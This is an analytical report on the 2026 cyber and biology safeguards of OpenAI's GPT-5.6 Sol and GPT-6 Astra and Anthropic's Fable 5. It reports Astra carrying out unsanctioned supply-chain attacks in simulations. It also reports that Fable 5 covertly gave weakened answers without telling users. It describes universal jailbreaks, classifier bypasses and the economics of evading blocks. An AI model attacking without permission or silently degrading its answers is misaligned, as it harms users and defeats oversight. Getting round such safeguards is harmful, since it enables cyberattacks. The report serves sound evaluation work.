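OpenAI followed GPT-5.5 with a family of three models, the most capable of which is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes a new layer of defence for Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, much as Anthropic's probes do. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses while another check determines whether to block it.

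OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company acknowledges that some of what they block is harmless, and it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold increase shows that the safeguards are stricter, but it doesn't measure how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

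AISI attacked the system over several rounds, and OpenAI made changes between rounds in response. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message.

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

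The safeguards did poorly, even allowing for the testers' unusual access. An ordinary attacker can't see the classifiers' labels and has to guess why an attempt failed, so an attack that took the testers hours could easily take days or weeks. OpenAI doesn't estimate the difference.

The card also omits the number of rounds and how long each one took. If each repair removed a large share of the remaining jailbreaks, AISI should have needed more time in each successive round. If the times stayed about the same, OpenAI was probably blocking single techniques while many others remained. AISI's expectation of further jailbreaks fits the second possibility better, but is consistent with both.

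Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, with similar help. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It says only that it "has worked to" reproduce and mitigate AISI's findings, and it doesn't report that AISI confirmed any of the fixes. FAR.AI has separately published a comparison of Sol's safeguards with those of three other models.

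### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each involve hundreds of steps.

| Set-up | Share of CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
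| Sol with the jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's performance, so here too, a developer could not count on jailbroken answers being worse. It also got past the model's own refusals almost completely. The system that blocks responses caused most of the fall from 83% to 10%, which is good evidence that runtime safeguards can add a lot of protection when the model's training has failed.

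The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied. AISI found others by hand within hours, so the automated search had not found them all. OpenAI does not give a CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks with the safeguards running, so the attacks cannot be compared directly.

OpenAI's figures for its monitors suggest the same difference between domains that AISI had described. On deliberately difficult examples, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, so it missed almost four times as large a share in cybersecurity. The AISI safeguard results in the card cover only cybersecurity, so they don't show how well Sol's biology safeguards would have held up.

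### What capability tests add

AISI also tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Reports often place these results beside the safeguard findings, but the cyberattack tests measure capability rather than safeguard strength, so testers want as little interference from safeguards as possible. For the GPT-5.5 capability tests, OpenAI gave AISI both a version representative of the launch model and one that refused fewer cyber requests.

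In one AISI simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. On expert-level cyber tasks, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, but the difference was within the margins of error. None of these figures measures the strength of a classifier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI stresses its capability tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access.

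AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access to the network and directed it to attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders and were simpler than real ones. Because some jailbreaks seem to preserve the model's abilities, an attacker who got past the classifiers could gain a fairly capable tool against poorly defended targets.

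### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make them hard to find. It therefore needed an argument for release that could hold despite AISI's results. That argument is mainly about what an attacker still has to do after getting past one layer of defence.

OpenAI points out that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of turns with the model. It argues that if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn, performance falls and the cost rises exponentially. For example, if an attacker has a 95% chance of getting through each turn, the chance of completing a 100-turn task without being blocked is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. An attacker who had to start again after every block would need about 170 attempts on average.

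If the attacker can instead resume from the last successful turn, the same task takes about 105 turns, and the attacker's effort hardly rises. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on blocks having lasting consequences, for example ending the session or getting the account banned. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task, and AISI found such jailbreaks.

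OpenAI also relies on the model's limits. It judged that Sol falls short of "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, because in testing the model could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The company's three worst scenarios are an attack on industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI believes groups who might attempt these still lack the skills, money or equipment, and that Sol's improvements don't necessarily remove those obstacles.

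This part of the case is an inability argument, so it holds even if the classifiers fail. The evidence is reasonably good. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol worked for days on widely used software without producing a complete exploit. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges in a set based on current software and hardware.

The inability argument is much less reassuring about weaker targets. OpenAI also wants its safeguards to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems. AISI's capability results suggest that Sol could help with some of those attacks, and its safeguard results suggest that experts could bypass the safeguards to get that help. For this threat, OpenAI has to rely on jailbreaks being hard to find, on account bans and on quick repairs.

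A third reason for release is that it could help defenders. OpenAI's tests suggest that Sol is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, wide access would let defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, though OpenAI warns that this opportunity may shrink as models get better at attacking.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who writes as thezvi, objects in *GPT-5.6* that requests for defensive work can yield much of the help an attacker wants. OpenAI's policy deliberately permits some work that is useful for both attack and defense, including human-led searches for vulnerabilities. When an attacker gets this kind of help, no classifier has failed, so a safeguard test would not record a problem. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore partly about what OpenAI chooses to permit, and better classifiers would not resolve it.

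The benefit to defenders also doesn't by itself justify a general release, because OpenAI could serve many of them through its trusted-access programme. A general release has to be justified by the benefit to defenders the programme would leave out, such as small companies and independent researchers, and by the model's many uses outside cybersecurity.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considered a fuller, unpublished version of the evidence before the company decided the safeguards were sufficient. The card includes no judgement from AISI on that decision. AISI found a jailbreak in every round, but it may still have thought the release acceptable if it considered the likely harm small enough.

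In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna, the smallest of the three models, in ChatGPT and widened access to them. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the update, describes the safeguards as the same set the company used in July.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. As of late November, no post title on AISI's blog mentioned a safeguard test of Astra or any later model. This is only weak evidence that no test took place, because AISI did not publish a separate post for its safeguard findings on GPT-5.6 either.

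AISI did publish a test of Astra in late September, but it examined what the model does without permission. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That is worrying, but it isn't evidence of whether a malicious user could get past the classifiers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to internal and external jailbreak testing and describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. OpenAI reports that the Astra model itself refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

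This greatly improves a layer that had been weak, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk, which should help against people who keep trying.

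OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related set of tests that excludes the runtime classifiers. The prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to look worse on them. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. Astra also improved against attackers that could adapt over several turns.

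Astra needs stronger safeguards than Sol because OpenAI can no longer make the same inability argument. The company judges that Astra reaches the Critical level, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one OpenAI test, Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so some doubt remains about how far the ability extends.

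OpenAI has accordingly become more concerned about narrow jailbreaks. With GPT-5.6, it was comparatively unconcerned about jailbreaks that worked on only one task. With Astra, it still prioritises reusable attacks, but it also tracks single failures that could enable an important step towards severe harm. Testing only for universal jailbreaks would miss some of these failures.

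## Claude Fable 5: suspended over a bypass, restored with a new classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later, after the US government placed it under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

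### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in their safeguards, according to a footnote in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, and said a general release would have to wait for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's system card. The underlying model had therefore become slightly more dangerous by June, and only better safeguards could justify a general release.

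Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Because a blocked attacker can still use Opus 4.8, a jailbreak matters only if it yields something that Opus 4.8 would not have provided.

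Anthropic couldn't argue that the model was incapable of serious harm, because it was advertising Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. Although it had other layers of defence, much of the case for general release therefore depended on the classifiers.

Anthropic reported several tests of the classifiers at launch. On its own cyber evaluations, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody was trying to evade them. An unnamed outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could start again when blocked. Anthropic says Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but the tasks were mostly simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the live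 system on more realistic tasks.

An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The calculation applied earlier to Constitutional Classifiers gives a 95% upper bound of about one discovery per 330 hours, which is weaker than the 2025 prototype's bound of one per 1,000 hours. Other outside testers also found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. Given its record with earlier systems, AISI might well have found a full one with more time.

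Anthropic disclosed all of this. It said its goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It did not say how slow or costly would be enough, or what kind of finding would lead it to withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a threshold for this purpose. Without one, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide what the Amazon finding meant.

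### From Amazon's warning to the order

Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Politico. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects this and other American press reports. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon had started testing on its own initiative. AI Central's newsletter commentary *Investor and Informant* notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud provider and a seller of competing models. Because these interests conflict, we can infer little from them about why Amazon spoke up.

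Accounts of the following day differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that the government spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw it, and that nobody had told it beforehand of a national security threat. The two times could both be right if long talks ended in a short deadline, but the accounts of what Anthropic knew are harder to reconcile.

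The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by cutting off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

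The bypass of Fable 5's classifiers does not by itself explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had access to the cyber abilities those classifiers block, so the bypass gave them nothing new. The government may have had a broader concern about which foreigners could access the underlying model, but it has not explained its reasoning.

### What Amazon's researchers found

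Anthropic describes the finding as a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models can do the same. After reviewing Amazon's report, it found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the exploit code gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison is less complete for finding the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the other models needed or whether its testers told them where in the code to look, which would have made the task much easier.

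The comparison also doesn't show what the technique could have done with harder material. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the paper at Anthropic's request. She reports in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a sensible way to test whether a safeguard responds, because the testers know what there is to find. An attacker would be more interested in flaws nobody has found yet. If the technique also worked on those, it might have given access to abilities that Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 lack.

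Anthropic says the technique "did not expose" any unique Mythos-level capability. To show that it could not, the company would need to test it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find and compare Fable 5's results with those of Opus 4.8. It reported no such test when it announced the model's return. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but it shows much less about the technique that produced them.

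Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that there was a bypass. In her view, the researchers got the model to do ordinary software defence work, and no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. That makes her account valuable, but it also means that Anthropic chose the only independent reader. She also has ties to the other side, as a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department.

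Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris acknowledges that they had not read the paper. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". This supports Anthropic on lifting the controls but conflicts with its reason for strict classifiers, which is that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the signatories are right, neither the order nor the strict classifiers were needed.

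### The unpublished security concern

Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports for CNN that the government, in a brief public account, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this bypass gave the model Mythos-level capabilities. This contradicts Anthropic's account, and the government published no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening as the order, said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government and had identified the report behind the order partly by inference.

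Semafor reported that the order may also have stemmed from officials' suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the technique, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter with it and that the company blocks access from China. Evidence that a hostile group had used the technique would make the order easier to defend, and a government might have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but outsiders can't give much weight to a suspicion without knowing its basis.

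Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, but he called for a transparent process and pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI in warfare, and Anthropic had sued.

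Anthropic also objected more broadly that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. That is probably true of any rule that makes one narrow jailbreak enough for a recall, given how often testers find them. It is less clear that the government was applying such a rule. Anthropic inferred the standard from a single unexplained decision, and the jailbreak, as the government described it, was not minor.

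The company also claimed that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This is a looser standard than the 2023 baseline it had used for Claude Opus 4. Meeting it also requires the classifiers to block access to Fable 5's extra abilities, and whether they did was in dispute.

At about the same time, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny, publicly posted what he presented as a separate bypass of Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. A user can get a model to answer after a refusal without defeating the classifiers around it, but Anthropic is much better placed than outsiders to check whether the classifiers were defeated in this case.

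### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation of why the Amazon finding was minor depends on the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The classifiers also block ambiguous and harmful requests. An ambiguous request, such as one to find vulnerabilities, clearly concerns security but might be for defence. A harmful one might ask for a chain of exploits.

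Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how far it gets past this boundary:

| Jailbreak | What it unblocks | Anthropic's view of it | What Anthropic had published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to be harmful | That the classifiers would block some benign requests, with no detailed boundary |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Typically low to moderate severity | No separate definition |
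| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most concerning | A definition in a footnote |

Anthropic places all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category. That is plausible given the margin, because the easiest jailbreaks to find should be those that get only slightly past the classifiers. But the category is wider than its name suggests, because Anthropic writes that a minor jailbreak can reach "ambiguously harmful behavior", although its diagram caption describes only requests inside the margin. Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and the Amazon researchers got the model to do this.

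In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should block and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find counts as "low-risk dual use", which overlaps considerably with the margin. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find counts as high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is fair, finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report counts as low-risk.

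The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. The high-risk list includes exploit development, with no exception for easy exploits, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The demonstration looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak if judged by the type of request, but minor if judged by what an attacker gained, because other models could write the same code. Moussouris describes the researchers' code as scripts for testing patches, which would make it defensive. One short program can fit all of these descriptions, so an outsider needs to know in advance which one decides the category.

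### Could anyone have tested the distinction beforehand?

Outsiders could test for universal jailbreaks before the order. Anthropic's launch footnote defined one as any prompt, script or harness (a program that runs the model) that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. A tester with access to Mythos 5 could run the same varied set of cyber tasks on it and on a jailbroken Fable 5. If the results were about the same, the jailbreak would be universal. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tried Mythos as well as Fable 5, which suggests they had this access.

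This definition is demanding, however. A technique that unlocked most dangerous tasks but needed some adjustment for each might not qualify. On 12 June, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. "No universal jailbreak" is a testable claim, but testers could disagree about a technique that meets only the looser definition.

The boundary between the margin and real harm was much harder for outsiders to test. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they covered exploitation and other offensive tasks. It did not publish the detailed list researchers needed to tell whether a successful bypass had reached only the margin or something harmful. That list came in July, after Anthropic had called the Amazon finding minor. Anthropic had plainly designed the classifiers to block some harmless requests,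 and users complained about this from the first day, so the timing doesn't show that it invented the distinction to excuse the finding. But outsiders could not check whether the boundary had stayed in the same place.

Anthropic predicts that the vast majority of jailbreaks won't unblock dangerous behaviour. Before launch, it could have given an outside body a set of requests, each labelled harmless, ambiguous or harmful by experts who didn't know how the classifiers would respond. Testers would then have attacked the system, and the body would have counted the successful attacks in each group. Such a count could confirm or refute the prediction, but Anthropic has published none.

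Anyone with the paper could have tested the comparison with weaker models at any point by giving the same code to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, without knowing anything about Anthropic's classifiers. This makes the comparison the strongest part of Anthropic's defence, even though the published results leave out most of the details a reader would need to check them.

### How the government lifted the order

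Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. In a 26 June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The letter didn't restore Fable 5. The government was evidently willing to rely on knowing who the users were before it would rely on classifiers that had to work for everyone.

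Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson describe Lutnick's second letter, which the New York Times had seen, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. The company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

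The letter, as reported, doesn't show who was right about the bypass. The government might have believed that the flaw was serious and that the new classifier fixed it. Or it might have concluded that the flaw was never serious, and accepted the classifier and the commitments to end the dispute. Lutnick's public statement that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 is consistent with either explanation.

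Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be a surprising judgment of the old safeguards, because the department had just restricted the model over a way around them. The quote comes from Anthropic's announcement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes it to the company. Anthropic doesn't give the hours of testing, level of access or success rate, or say whether CAISI tried variants of Amazon's technique. Until CAISI publishes its own account, the remark is mainly evidence that testing took place.

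The dates, the scope of the order and the lifting of the controls are better supported, since they appear in independent press reports, some based on government letters. Anthropic is the main source for the claims that the technique was narrow, that weaker models matched its results and that the new classifier stops it. Moussouris agrees from her own reading that the technique was narrow, and she and the signatories of the open letter say that other models can find the same bugs. No outside measurement of the classifier's performance is public.

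### The new classifier

To restore Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may provide information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

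Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on, how much the wording and the code varied, or how often the old classifiers had stopped the same attempts. If 1% of attempts succeeded at random, someone who tried 100 times without being banned would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The successes may instead all come from a few unusual pieces of code, in which case most attackers would never succeed and a few would succeed every time.

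The 99% figure covers one known technique, which leaves a larger uncertainty about the variants attackers will try once they learn that it no longer works. Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment gives some reason for optimism, but the attackers in it weren't responding to the retrained classifier. A better test would give skilled people the new classifier and Amazon's paper, then measure how long they took to get the same behaviour another way. A safety case could use that time to estimate the extra effort the fix imposes, which can't be calculated from the 99% figure.

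The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who repeated Amazon's exact test would therefore lose very little, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them. The classifier adds real protection only if the technique could also have produced something beyond Opus 4.8's abilities. If Anthropic is right that the finding was harmless, we should expect less security from the fix.

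Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Its July list includes debugging and fixing known vulnerabilities among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. The company had already set an unusually wide margin for this model, and it widened the blocking further in response to a finding it considered minor.

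Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, and that attackers could carry on with other models. Her evidence that defenders were hindered is mostly Anthropic's own admission, which includes no rate. She is right that a classifier can't distinguish a defender from an attacker when both ask for the same repair, but how much work the new classifier disrupts has to be measured.

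Restricting access is the last resort in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but the government imposed it at the start. The suspension also removed the usual time pressure, because nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic retrained the classifier. The 19 days between shutdown and return therefore don't show how long customers would have been exposed if the model had stayed online, and Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready. It also hasn't said whether its monitoring had flagged the Amazon researchers before their findings reached the White House, though it keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days and should have been able to check.

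## What Fable 5's blocking cost legitimate users

The July classifier added to the blocking that Fable 5's users had faced since launch. Anthropic had released the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it chose this knowing it would frustrate legitimate users.

The classifiers on Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it had become worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and because its models could now do some real scientific work, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Well-funded groups can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a classifier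 that looks only for obvious weapons questions may miss them. Blocking the whole subject stops these groups, but it also blocks everyone else who asks about it.

### Three percentages

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is easy to confuse with two much smaller ones.

| Figure | What it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
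| Under 5% | All the classifiers that visibly sent Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8 at launch | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| 0.05% | The weapons classifiers that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Share of traffic refused |
| About 0.03% | Hidden limits on Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models | Share of traffic affected, as estimated at launch |

Anthropic originally estimated about 0.03% for the hidden limits, according to both the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The website Noqta gives roughly 0.05%, but it may have confused the estimate with the Sonnet 4.5 figure.

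The share of sessions interrupted can be much higher than the share of exchanges blocked, because one blocked exchange is enough to count the whole session as interrupted. A classifier that blocked 0.05% of exchanges at random would interrupt about 0.5% of sessions that lasted ten exchanges and nearly 5% of sessions that lasted 100. The first two figures in the table could therefore reflect equally strict classifiers, although they come from different systems.

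The three figures don't separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so none of them is a rate of false refusals. They are also averages. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

For about two days, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false refusals. Anthropic apologised for choosing the hidden version and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible one. Telling people that a classifier has blocked them is clearly fairer to them, but it also lets attackers know when they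 have failed, so a developer may have to block more harmless requests to compensate.

### What users reported

*It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report on Fable 5's refusals, collected complaints from the model's first days. Developers filed bug reports about blocks on harmless messages. One developer said Fable 5 had refused to help edit an application security architect's résumé, and another asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for non-research laboratories. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the classifiers treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

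Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The software developer Osmani considered the model the best tool he had for hard problems, but described its guardrails as "real friction today". Complaints like these show that the classifiers stopped work with no plausible connection to weapons or hacking, but not how common false refusals were, because people rarely post about requests that went through.

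According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. This may explain some of the odder blocks. A request to tidy the formatting of a security architect's résumé, for example, could trigger a block because the résumé is full of vocabulary that the cyber classifiers look for.

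A block can also affect later answers. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and the original request, which is still in the conversation, may then trigger the classifiers again. Developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get no answer at all unless they have set up a fallback. According to the help page, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges developers for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has written anything. Requests that the cyber classifiers block at that point are free.

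The blocking also made it harder for independent testers to tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

### What the cyber classifiers are meant to block

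Some of the blocking in cybersecurity was policy rather than error. The list Anthropic published in July divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
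| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it, though the safety margin catches some |

Security professionals lose most in the second category. Penetration testing means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that such tasks are part of a security professional's daily work. Often nothing in the request can prove that the client agreed, so the classifiers block authorised testers by design, and a more accurate classifier would not help them. At launch, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 for such work, with access through a verification programme.

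This also affects how a developer counts its mistakes. An authorised tester whose harmless request is blocked would consider it a false refusal, but it counts as a correct block under Anthropic's categories. A company could therefore report very few false positives while shutting a whole profession out of its best model.

According to the help page, which also covers the successor model Fable 5.1, people doing routine cybersecurity tasks should still expect "high fallback rates". Anthropic did narrow what it blocks in September. Any user can now have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Interventions can fall despite the wider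 margin if the newly permitted activity had caused many of the blocks.

The June suspension followed a report that researchers had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic was allowing that kind of request by default in a more capable model.

### The August revision for biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, or list of rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products.

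Anthropic expected most of the benefit to go to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and blocked requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. To illustrate the difficulty, it cited captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who need such material would have to use a trusted-access programme.

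The 85% figure is also a rough measure of how crude the launch classifier was. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, about 85% of the biology requests the old one blocked are ones Anthropic now considers acceptable. If the new classifier misses dangerous requests that the old one caught, the launch classifier was somewhat more accurate than this suggests.

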